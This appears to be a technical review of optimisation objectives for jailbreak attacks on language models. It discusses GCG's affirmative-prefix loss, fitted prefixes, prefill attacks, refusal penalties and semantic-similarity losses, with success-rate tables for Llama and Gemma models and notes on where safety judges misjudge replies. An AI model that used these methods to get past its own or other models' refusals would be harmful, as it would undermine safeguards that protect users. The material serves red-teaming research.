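Since the loss stops at the end of the target opening, the derivation covers only those first few words. The entropy of a whole reply splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{reply}) = H(\text{opening}) + H(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

Making the target opening certain removes the first term and leaves the entropy of whatever follows, which can be large. If the pancake model always begins "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and then picks one of ten recipes at random, the opening has zero entropy but the whole reply has 2.30 nats, or ten effective replies. But if the model writes a thin-pancake recipe after "Sure" and a thick-pancake recipe after "To make pancakes", fixing the opening also determines the recipe.

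So it matters whether an agreeing opening happens to lead into narrow continuations, and there is some evidence that it does. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. For a reply of $N$ tokens it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(\text{reply})}{N}\right)$$

Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-70B, a base model without chat training, write most of each reply. Wherever its most likely next token had a low probability, a small chat model supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the reply, and they were enough to lower the base model's branching factor. The researchers conclude that words such as "Sure" lead the model to predictable continuations that it had learned before chat training.

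That would extend the rigidity of the opening into the answer, but Yang and colleagues did not test attack text. They used ordinary questions, and the chat model could supply any word, not only an agreeing phrase. Another of their experiments suggests a possible opposite effect. When they replaced the start of the context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. GCG's added text often looks like random characters too, so it might keep the continuation more varied for a while.

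Changing how a reply starts also doesn't always change the variety of what follows. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took models that normally reason before answering and made them start with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell on harder tasks, but the diversity of the final answers stayed about the same in almost every case and rose slightly in stories. For these models, most of the narrowness came from the weights rather than from how the output began.

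The affirmative objective directly explains repetitive openings but only indirectly explains repetitive answers. If the answers are also alike, the cause may be how the tester generates them or how the developer trained the model.

### Greedy decoding as a rival explanation

Greedy decoding always gives the same reply to a given prompt, so when a tester collects only greedy replies, any impression of rigidity comes from comparing replies to different requests. Geisler and colleagues treat the greedy reply as an approximation of the distribution's mode, its most likely outcome. If one opening has a probability of 40%, six alternatives have 10% each, and all seven begin with different tokens, every greedy reply will start with the 40% opening.

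In the two-prompt example, greedy decoding hides the difference between the prompts. If all the refusals start with "Sorry", that word has a probability of 0.70 under prompt A and 0.35 under prompt B, in both cases more than any single compliant opening. Both greedy replies are refusals, so a test that relies on them would record two failures. The best argument for the affirmative objective is that an attack gets a compliant greedy reply only if each token of that reply is the most probable at its step, and concentrating probability on a single opening is one way to do that.

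Sampling at a low temperature has the same effect, but milder. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets a new probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.70 as the first token and three alternatives have 0.10 each.

| Decoding | Probability of "Sure" | Effective number of first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
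| Greedy | 1 | 1 |

Beyer and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7 in most of their experiments, so greedy decoding is unlikely to be the only cause of the recitals they found. They used the same setting for both objectives, so decoding is also unlikely to explain the difference between them. Greedy replies succeeded 16.43% of the time and single sampled replies 14.07%, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.063$), though similar success rates don't imply similar diversity.

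Decoding settings may also matter less for chat models than for base models, because sampling will rarely pick alternatives that have almost no probability. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on science and engineering questions under several settings. When they switched from their default to the most random setting, Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 3.3% of its accuracy, while its base model lost 18.6%. They put the typical loss for chat models below 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8%, compared with 31.5% for its base model. Accuracy is only a rough proxy for variety, since very different texts can give the same answer. Still, the results suggest that much of the sameness is already in the distribution before any decoding method trims it.

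### Low diversity from post-training

Post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including safety training, narrows replies even without an attack. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, mainly on Llama 2 and Llama 3, it reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in the most extreme cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings ($12^5$) and the post-trained model about 2.5 ($1.2^5$). A tester who finds three effective openings under attack may therefore be seeing the model's usual behaviour.

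Newer models show the same pattern. Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family whose developers published the model after each stage of training. They drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the replies' embeddings were. The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final reasoning model and 0.11 for the final instruction-following model. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct replies, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

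The loss of diversity depended heavily on the training. Changes in the table are percentages of the base model's diversity. Preference training here means learning from pairs of replies in which one is better than the other.

| Olmo 3 model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction-following | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
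| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the reasoning model's large early drop in variety to its training data, which consisted of examples written by only two other models. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, because the instruction-following model started from the already narrowed reasoning model. Some of the lost variety consisted of incorrect replies. When they counted only correct replies, 83.4% of the drop remained on a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, but only 38% remained on one set of programming problems.

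*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that models that matched the post-training data more closely had lower semantic diversity. More post-training examples reduced diversity further, and larger post-trained models were less diverse than smaller ones, though base models did not show this trend. These results are consistent with how fine-tuning works. A model trained on many different replies to the same prompt can lower its loss by reproducing their variety, but if the examples are alike, fitting them more closely makes its output more uniform.

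Training with a reward narrows replies in a different way from exact matching. Dierking and colleagues give the standard formula for the optimum when a penalty keeps the model near its base version:

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model finds two pancake recipes equally likely. If their rewards differ by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 10, the recipe with the higher reward becomes about 148 times as likely as the other. Small differences in reward can therefore make the model give nearly the same reply every time. But two replies with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities, whereas the exact-match loss gives no credit to a paraphrase, however good it is.

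This narrowing can persist when the prompt changes. As Dierking and colleagues trained their models further towards one side of a value question, explicit instructions to take the other side became less effective. An attack also acts through the prompt, so it may get past a refusal without restoring the variety that post-training removed. This is an inference from harmless tasks, since none of these post-training studies attacked a model.

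Post-training and the affirmative objective seem to make outputs repetitive in different ways. After post-training, Olmo 3's replies became more alike in meaning, while their wording stayed varied or became more so. On story prompts, the length-corrected count of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The affirmative objective leads the model to repeat the exact words of a target opening, which it might rarely use otherwise. Post-training is therefore the likelier cause if a pancake model under attack keeps giving the same recipe in different words, while the affirmative objective is likelier if the model keeps starting with the attacker's phrase and then gives different recipes.

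## Why the right opening often does not lead to an answer

A model under attack can write "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and then stop, change the subject or apologise, all without raising the exact-match loss. The affirmative objective also fails to count recipes that start with other words.

### Misspecified and overconstrained objectives

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) named these two faults in *AdvPrefix*. An objective is misspecified if it counts replies that do not answer the request as successes, and overconstrained if it excludes replies that would answer it. The affirmative objective is both, because it accepts every reply that begins with the target opening and no others.

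An ideal objective would accept exactly the replies that answer the request. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of those replies, the loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(x) = -\ln \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because a request has far too many possible answers. The affirmative objective replaces it with a sum over all replies that start with the target opening. That sum is easy to compute because it equals the probability of the opening.

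How well this substitute works depends on what follows the opening. Let $p$ be the probability of the target opening, $c$ the chance that a reply with this opening goes on to answer, and $b$ the same chance for replies that start differently. Then

$$P(\text{answer}) = p\,c + (1-p)\,b$$

The exact-match loss depends only on $p$, the probability of the target opening. Suppose an attack makes "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" 90% likely, but a recipe follows only 10% of the time, and replies with other openings never contain one. The chance of getting a recipe is then 9%. If the attack instead makes a different target opening 50% likely, and a recipe follows that opening 80% of the time, the chance rises to 40%, even though the loss is higher (0.69 instead of 0.11).

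Reducing one fault tends to worsen the other. An opening that runs on into "Step 1: whisk the flour" leaves less room for an empty reply, but fewer real recipes begin that way, and the model is less likely to produce it. Zhu and colleagues found that longer openings tended to lead to answers more often but were less probable before the search began.

### What 800 labelled replies contained

To see how the affirmative objective fails, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on four open models from 2023 and 2024, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and labelled the 800 resulting replies by hand. A success had to be complete and faithful, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three kinds, which look like this for the pancake model:

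- A direct refusal declines from the start.
- An incomplete reply begins with "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and then ends, or adds only an apology.
- An unfaithful reply is longer but does not give what the user asked for. It might give a recipe from a video game, or joke that the user should plant the pancake and water it daily.

About 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused and never gave an incomplete reply. Gemma-2 rarely refused, and nearly all its failures were incomplete or unfaithful. The paper's main experiment, which used a judge instead of hand labels, shows the same pattern:

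| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attack had similarly low success rates on Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but for different reasons, which the success rate alone does not show. It seldom got past refusal on Llama-2, while on Gemma-2 it nearly always did but still got few answers.

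Lowering the loss didn't solve this. In the hand-labelled data, attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and over 80% of attacks still failed. Giving the search a longer attack text, which lowers the loss further, doubled success on Llama-2 from 13.0% to 26.1%. On Llama-3, success rose only from 12.8% to 16.4%, and on the other two models it fell slightly. One would expect these results if the search already produced the opening often enough on the newer models and attacks failed because of what the models wrote next.

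Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to recover after a phrase like "Sure, here is". That would explain why these models so often started with the target phrase and then didn't answer. They are guessing from the replies, though, and other differences in training could produce the same behaviour.

### Supplying the opening outright

Even when the loss is low, a better search might have worked. Zhu and colleagues avoided the search by writing the target opening into the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. This makes $p$ equal to one and the loss zero, so the success rate measures $c$ directly.

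When every reply was guaranteed to begin with agreement, these models no longer refused directly. But success was not much higher than under the GCG attack, because incomplete and unfaithful replies remained common.

One gap in the test is that $c$ can depend on the prompt as well as the opening, so a model given GCG's added text might continue differently from one without it. In a related check across four models and 50 requests, Zhu and colleagues found that success with supplied openings correlated with success under full attacks. Supplied openings are therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to what happens under attack.

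### How judges missed the empty replies

Zhu and colleagues compared hand labels with three existing judges and a judge of their own that gave more weight to completeness and faithfulness. On Gemma-2, the attack success rate was about 10% according to the hand labels and up to nearly 40% according to existing judges.

| Judge | Agreement, all four models | Agreement, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.6% | 76.0% |
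| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| AdvPrefix judge | 91.8% | 86.0% |

None of the judges misclassified a direct refusal as a success. Their errors were on incomplete and unfaithful replies, which older models gave less often. Zhu and colleagues think this is why judges built on older models' replies did worse on newer models. Sarcastic replies were especially hard to judge. StrongREJECT gave a score of 0.93 out of 1 to a reply that pretended a dangerous request was about gardening.

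Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since the hand labels required a realistic answer and HarmBench doesn't. The comparison also favours StrongREJECT a little, because Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off score to fit the same labelled replies. Neither point explains why a judge would accept a reply that contains only the opening.

### An objective over several openings

A wider choice of openings makes an objective less constrained. Zhu and colleagues replaced the single target with a set $S$ of openings and minimised

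$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = -\ln \sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid x)$$

This has the same form as the ideal loss, with a small set of openings in place of all possible answers. No opening in the set may be the beginning of another, because the sum would then count some replies twice. If the set has only one opening, the formula becomes the ordinary exact-match loss.

The objective adds the probabilities of the openings in the set before taking the logarithm, so the loss depends only on their total, not on how it is divided. Suppose the set contains "Here is a pancake recipe" and "To make pancakes". An attack that gives them probabilities of 0.40 each and one that gives them 0.79 and 0.01 both have a total of 0.80, and so the same loss of 0.22. If the objective instead added the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, the losses would be 1.83 and 4.84, and the search would favour the even split.

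The log of a sum therefore permits varied openings but doesn't reward them. Its gradient shows what a search is likely to do with this freedom:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_S = -\sum_{s \in S} \frac{p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s' \in S} p(s' \mid x)} \nabla \ln p(s \mid x)$$

The search weights each opening by its current share of the set's total probability, so if "Here is a pancake recipe" has nine tenths of the probability, it gets nine tenths of the weight. The search can then settle on whichever opening is easiest, and the replies may be as rigid as before. With four openings in the set, as in the experiments, the loss can be zero with anywhere from one to four effective openings.

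Zhu and colleagues deliberately designed it this way, since an attacker does equally well whether a model always starts with "Here is a guide" or always starts with "Here is a comprehensive guide". They tested each attack on a greedy reply, so their experiments don't show whether several target openings made the replies to one prompt more varied.

### Whether number or fit explains the gain

Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here is" with openings chosen separately for each model and request. They favoured phrases that the model was likely to produce and that tended to lead to an answer. They tested both a single opening of this kind and a set of four, so the effect of better-fitting openings can be separated from the effect of having more targets.

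| Model | "Sure, here is" | One fitted opening | Several fitted openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3 | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

Most of the gain came from changing to one fitted opening, which raised success by 28 percentage points on average. Adding more openings raised it by another 3.6 points, almost all of which came from Llama-3.1. The paper reports averages of four runs on 50 requests, so a difference of two points is about four replies in 200 and could easily be chance. The 15-point gain from adding openings on Llama-3.1 is harder to attribute to chance, but it shrank to 7.5 points with a longer attack text.

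These experiments can't rule out that the number of openings matters more when the openings fit the model badly, because none of them used a set of generic phrases such as "Sure", "Of course" and "Absolutely". Such a set might help by including at least one phrase that suits the model.

Fit covers both how easily an attack can produce the opening and how often an answer follows it. The breakdown of failures roughly separates the two. The next table shows the share of replies that were direct refusals and, among the rest, the share that answered the request. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's percentages.

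| Model | Refusals, "Sure, here is" | Refusals, one fitted opening | Answers among the rest, "Sure, here is" | Answers among the rest, one fitted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 72.3% | 70.0% | 47% | 80% |
| Llama-3 | 45.6% | 23.7% | 24% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 | 48.3% | 18.0% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemma-2 | 4.0% | 17.0% | 12% | 51% |

On every model, a reply that did not refuse was much more likely to contain an answer. Refusals fell sharply only on Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. On Gemma-2 they became more common, so the whole improvement there came from what followed the opening. Misspecification was therefore the more general problem, while difficulty producing the opening mattered mainly on two of the four models.

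A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Llama-3 tends to start its replies with "Here" rather than "Sure", so Zhu and colleagues shortened the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is" and reran GCG, which then reached lower final losses. They write in the text that success rates also rose, but in the figure's caption they say only that the rates stayed the same or improved slightly. An opening can therefore suit the model's style without making an answer much more likely, and part of the drop in loss may be due to the shorter target.

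These results are weaker because the judge that scored the attacks had also helped to select the openings, so an opening that exploited the judge's errors would have looked successful. However, the gains were also large under the other three judges in an experiment where the search wrote the whole prompt instead of adding text to the request. On Llama-3, those judges gave success rates of 15% to 38% with the original objective and 82% to 84% with a fitted opening. The rise from 14% to 80% in the abstract of *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) comes from this set-up.

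Later work on supplied openings suggests that matching the opening to the model still matters for newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports that some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but remained vulnerable to ones tailored to them.

### Token shift

Incomplete replies show that an attack can produce the opening and still fail. The loss can also be low even though the model hardly ever starts the opening. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this token shift. It arises because the loss weights every token of the target equally, while the first token often determines whether the model refuses.

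Two attack prompts, C and D, might target the same ten-token opening. Prompt C makes the first token very unlikely but every later token nearly certain. Prompt D gives every token a probability of 0.60.

| | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Mean loss per token | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the whole target | 1.7% | 0.6% |
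| Greedy reply | starts with another word, probably "Sorry" | contains the whole target |

Prompt C has the lower loss, but prompt D makes the model start correctly 30 times as often. The later tokens get high probabilities under prompt C because the loss computes each probability as if the model had already written the earlier tokens. The word "pancake" is an obvious continuation after "Sure, here is a", but the model doesn't get that far in 98% of its replies.

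The loss correctly ranks Prompt C first, since that prompt makes the complete target more likely, but the likelihood of the exact target is a poor measure of whether the model will answer. A reply that departs from the target at the sixth token may well contain a recipe, while one that departs at the first token is probably a refusal. Zhou and colleagues blame the averaging across tokens, but dividing every prompt's loss by ten doesn't change how the prompts rank.

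Their remedy is to give early tokens more weight. As printed, the paper's formula multiplies each token's probability by a weight, but the logarithm turns that into a constant added to the loss, which affects nothing. For the weights to work as the paper describes, they have to multiply the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(x) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} w_i \ln p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{i}{H}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

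Here $H$ is the number of tokens in the target and $p_i$ is the probability of its $i$-th token, given the ones before it. The weight falls from almost 1 at the start of the target to 0.5 at the end. In the example, this weighting gives prompt C a loss of 0.403 and prompt D a loss of 0.405. The gap has almost closed, but prompt C still has the lower loss, so a weighting this gentle can correct only milder cases.

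### A test of loss against success

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the attack text with the lowest loss is the most successful. They ran GCG, sampled 50 candidate texts at regular intervals, and measured the success rate of each. The text with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either over the whole search or in the last group of 50. In the last group, this held whether success was measured by refusal matching or by the HarmBench judge.

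The result shows that the lowest loss doesn't guarantee the highest success. It doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because showing that would require a correlation or a similar measure. The test also didn't measure the first token's loss separately, so it can't confirm that token shift was the cause, and misspecification would produce the same pattern.

When Zhou and colleagues used their own loss instead, the most successful text in the last group had the lowest loss. They present this as illustrating the ideal case. Their loss combines early-token weighting with a penalty on refusals, so the illustration can't show which part helped.

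The paper's examples of scoring errors include a rigid failure in which the model repeats the target and never answers. For a pancake request, the reply would be "Here is a pancake recipe. Here is a pancake recipe. Here is a pancake recipe." This fully satisfies the affirmative objective, and refusal matching counts it as a success. In another example, the model agrees, offers further help and stops without having given any. The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurs.

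To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues added a model that looks for contradictions between the request and the reply, or between neighbouring sentences. This suits replies that agree and then refuse. It seems less suited to replies that just repeat the target, because a repeated sentence doesn't contradict the one before it.

### Why refusals are easier to specify

Zhou and colleagues justify the penalty on refusals by arguing that it is easier to describe what the model should avoid than everything it might say instead. Refusals use a small stock of phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot", whereas answers vary with the request and can begin in many ways.

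If $r$ is the probability of a refusal, the obvious penalty is $\ln r$, but this falls without limit as $r$ approaches zero and would swamp the rest of the loss. Zhou and colleagues use the "unlikelihood" loss instead, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\ln(1 - r)$$

It reaches zero when refusals disappear. The full objective adds this term, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the weighted affirmative loss.

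The refusal term changes which replies get credit. In the earlier comparison of two pancake prompts, the exact-match loss favoured prompt A, with 70% refusals, over prompt B, with 35%. The refusal term is 1.20 for A and 0.43 for B, so it favours B, which gives more compliance and more variety. But when the refusal term is added to the unweighted exact-match loss, B wins only if $\alpha$ is greater than about 2.3. With a smaller $\alpha$, A still wins because the exact-match loss rewards one particular phrase.

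Avoiding refusals is also a weak standard, because the refusal term alone accepts any reply that isn't a refusal, even one unrelated to the request. The term makes the objective less constrained but more misspecified, which is a good reason to keep some reward for agreement. The combined objective succeeded clearly more often than GCG on Llama-2, while both attacks came close to 100% on the easier Vicuna and Mistral models. In the *AdvPrefix* experiments, only 4% of Gemma-2's replies under the affirmative objective were refusals, so suppressing refusals would not prevent most of its failures.

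### Superfluous constraints and transfer to other models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that overconstrained objectives make a prompt optimised on one model less likely to work on others. Many prompts might work on several models, but a search that requires one exact phrase can produce a prompt that works only on the model it was optimised on.

They identify two unnecessary constraints on an attack. The "response pattern constraint" comes from the difference between the target opening and the way the model would naturally begin an answer. If the target is "Sure, here's how to make pancakes" and the model would start with "To make pancakes", the loss stays high even when the attack works. The "token tail constraint" comes from the later tokens of the target. It penalises a reply for saying "small pancakes" instead of "pancakes", or for putting "Step 1" in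 bold.

To remove the first demand, the prompt specifies the opening the model should use, so the target matches the natural start of the reply. To remove the second, the loss covers only the first few tokens. The table shows the success rate on the model used for the search and the average success rate across seven other models.

| Demands removed | Llama-3 (search model) | Seven other models | Llama-2 (search model) | Seven other models |
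|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Token tail only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Response pattern only | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

Most of the gain comes from removing the response pattern constraint. Dropping the later tokens didn't help by itself, and when combined with removing the constraint, it made a clear further difference only on Llama-3. Even this difference is uncertain, because the success rate on Llama-3 with only the constraint removed had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over three runs.

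The baseline already used "Here is" for Llama-3 and "Sure, here" for Llama-2, so matching the first word to the model had not removed the problem. This agrees with the modest effect of "Here is" in the *AdvPrefix* experiment. But the comparison changes more than the objective, because the other models are also instructed to begin with a certain phrase, and that instruction may raise success directly. Transfer to better-defended models also remained low. With texts optimised on Llama-3, success on GPT-4 rose from 5.8% to 13.5%.

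Relaxing the loss can make openings more rigid if the prompt supplies the wording that the loss no longer enforces. In the examples that Yang and colleagues show, texts produced with the original objective led different models to begin in different ways, some with an answer and some with a refusal or a complaint about unreadable text. With the relaxed objective, every model began with the requested phrase. They count this as an advantage because it gives the attacker more control.

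### Averages over many requests

Attackers often want one text that works for many requests, so they average the exact-match loss over requests as well. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that this average is unreliable. A request's loss can stay above zero long after the attack has succeeded on it, so the search may keep lowering the loss on easy requests while hard ones fail.

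Suppose one attack text has to work for two requests, one about pancakes and one about waffles, and the target opening is a single token. Raising that token's probability from 0.60 to 0.99 for pancakes reduces that request's loss by 0.50, but the greedy reply already began correctly. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.55 for waffles reduces the loss by only 0.45, but turns a likely refusal into agreement. Choosing between these changes by average loss would therefore select the pancake change, which doesn't affect either greedy reply.

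Xiao and colleagues don't report how strongly the averaged loss correlates with success. Their best evidence comes from changing how the search chooses its final text. One version took the candidate with the lowest average loss. Another also considered how many requests had a low loss and how high the loss was on the hardest ones. With GCG on Llama-2, the first version succeeded on 55.0% of requests and the second on 78.7%. All the added measures still come from the exact-match loss, so the experiment is evidence only against relying on its average.

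The numbers look preliminary. A note under one appendix table says its standard deviations are placeholders, and some of the averages in the main table don't match the rows above them. For one attack, the seven success rates average 58.7%, but the table gives 64.1%. Most of the tested models are also old, including Llama-2 and GPT-3.5.

Higher success again came with replies closer to the target. Xiao and colleagues compared the replies with HarmBench's target responses using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts from their token embeddings. For GCG, the average score over seven other models rose from 62.3 to 67.7 with the new search. Some of this increase may only reflect fewer refusals, since a refusal resembles the target less than an answer does.

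## What a semantic similarity term changes

An objective can reward any reply that is close in meaning to the target opening, rather than only the exact wording. If the target is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", then "Of course, here is how to make pancakes" could score almost as high, even though the attacker never wrote it down.

In *SEMINAR*, Yang, Weng and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to attacks that add optimised text after a request. They argue that exact matching makes the target too rigid, so attacks too often end in a stock refusal. They propose a "non-exact match loss based on semantic similarity" and give early tokens extra weight to counter token shift. They claim more diverse agreeing replies and more successful attacks, but the abstract gives no formula for the loss and no figures. It also doesn't make clear whether "diverse" refers to replies to one prompt or across requests.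 Because the method makes two changes at once, we can't tell from its overall success how much the similarity term contributed.

### A generic similarity loss

The simplest loss of this kind adds a similarity term to the exact-match loss. This is a generic form, and SEMINAR's own loss may differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}(x) = -\ln p(s^{\star} \mid x) + \lambda \left(1 - \cos\big(e(y), e(s^{\star})\big)\right)$$

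Here $e$ turns a text into its embedding, $y$ is the opening of the model's reply, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the similarity term. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the term is zero for the target opening itself. A model can open its reply in many ways, so it makes sense to use the average cosine over all of them:

$$\bar{c}(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, c(y), \qquad c(y) = \cos\big(e(y), e(s^{\star})\big)$$

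The reference text doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. NonTextual Target Attack, for example, compares replies with the model's own current reply.

The weight determines how much credit a paraphrase gets. Suppose a search can move a little probability away from refusals, which have a cosine of $r$ with the target. Moving it to the target opening, which has probability $p$, lowers the loss by $1/p + \lambda(1-r)$ per unit of probability. Moving it to another opening with cosine $c$ lowers the loss by $\lambda(c-r)$. As a share of the target's credit, the other opening therefore gets

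$$\rho(c) = \frac{\lambda(c-r)}{1/p + \lambda(1-r)}$$

The table uses $p = 0.10$ and invented cosine similarities of 0.9 for a paraphrase, 0.6 for a remark about pancakes as a breakfast food, and 0.3 for a refusal.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Target opening | Paraphrase | Remark about breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 18% |
| 100 | 100% | 75% | 38% |
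| Similarity term alone | 100% | 86% | 43% |

When the similarity term has a weight of zero, the attack accepts only replies that start with one target string. As the weight grows, it also gives credit to openings with similar meanings, and the credit falls gradually as the meaning moves further from the target's. An attacker who wants a sharp cutoff can set a minimum cosine similarity. A minimum of 0.9 accepts every opening whose embedding is within about 26 degrees of the target's.

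The region also includes openings that don't lead to an answer. The similarity term gives credit to the remark about breakfast as well as the paraphrase, so the objective becomes less overconstrained but, in this respect, more misspecified.

The required weight depends on the embedding. In the earlier comparison of two pancake prompts, prompt A, with 30% target openings and 70% refusals, scored better on the exact-match loss than prompt B, with 5% target openings, 60% paraphrases and 35% refusals. With the cosines above, the average similarity is 0.51 for A and about 0.70 for B, so B scores better overall once the weight exceeds 9.7. If the embedding gave refusals a cosine of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the averages would be 0.79 and about 0.84, and B would score better only with a weight above about 40.

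### Permitting diversity without rewarding it

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, c(y) \le \max_{y} c(y)$$

The two sides are equal only when all the probability sits on openings that share the highest cosine. The target opening has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the similarity term is optimized only when the model always produces the target, unless another opening's embedding points in the same direction. The exact-match loss has the same optimum, so the combined loss does too, whatever the weight. The entropy of the openings at that optimum is zero, as it was without the similarity term.

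With a semantic similarity term, the search gains much less from making the model favour one paraphrase over the others. Suppose four paraphrases have cosines of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. If the model uses them equally often, the average is 0.885, and if it always uses the first, the average is 0.90. Collapsing to one wording therefore gains only 0.015, multiplied by the term's weight, whereas raising one opening from 25% to certainty under the exact-match loss gains 1.39 nats. The term still doesn't reward variety. If all four paraphrases had the same cosine, an even split and a total collapse would score the same, as they do under the loss over several openings in *AdvPrefix*.

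To reward diversity, an objective has to score the spread itself. One way is to maximise the average similarity plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the openings. If the model could produce any distribution, the best one would be

$$P(y \mid x) \propto e^{c(y)/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and only the four paraphrases available, their probabilities would be 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, which is almost four effective openings. A refusal with a cosine of 0.3 would be about 400 times less likely than the best paraphrase, but one with a cosine of 0.88 would be as likely as the third paraphrase. The entropy reward therefore only helps if the embedding places refusals far from the target, because otherwise it would spread probability to refusals as well.

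This result can change when an attack scores a single greedy reply, as some do. The similarity term then depends only on that reply, however varied the sampled replies are.

The order of averaging also matters. If an objective averages the embeddings before taking the cosine, a mixture of openings can score higher than any opening in it. For example, two openings that lie 26 degrees from the target on opposite sides each have a cosine of 0.9, but their average points in the same direction as the target and scores 1. The objective therefore rewards balance around the target rather than variety, and a model that always recites the target also scores 1.

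None of this contradicts the claim that *SEMINAR* makes replies more diverse. Real searches stop long before they reach the optimum, and one that gives paraphrases credit is less likely to eliminate them before it stops. Replies could well be more varied than under exact matching. But if the loss resembles the generic form, this variety is a by-product and can disappear if the search continues.

### Four hard cases for the pancake request

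Similarity in meaning also has to track whether the reply answers the request. A crude cosine similarity, computed from word counts instead of a trained embedding, shows what can go wrong when the target opening is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". If neither text repeats a word, this cosine is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' word counts.

| Reply | Word-count cosine | Does the user get a recipe? |
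|---|---|---|
| "Of course, this is how to make pancakes", then a recipe | 0.14 | yes |
| "Sorry, I can't share a pancake recipe" | 0.46 | no |
| "Oh sure, here is a pancake recipe: buy one" | 0.82 | no |
| "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", then nothing | 1.00 | no |

The cosine for the first reply covers only its opening. That reply is the only useful one, but it scores lowest. A trained embedding should rate the paraphrase much higher, which is the reason to use one.

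No embedding can fix the last case, because the reply is identical to the target and their cosine similarity is therefore always 1. Comparing the whole reply with the target opening could make things worse, because a full recipe also covers flour, eggs and frying, and so may be further from the target than the empty reply. On a model like Gemma-2, which rarely refused but also rarely answered, a term that compares replies with an agreeing phrase would not fix the main problem.

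The refusal and the sarcastic reply are different because an embedding could in principle separate them from the target. Both share the target's topic and much of its wording but reverse or undercut its meaning.

### How embeddings treat negation

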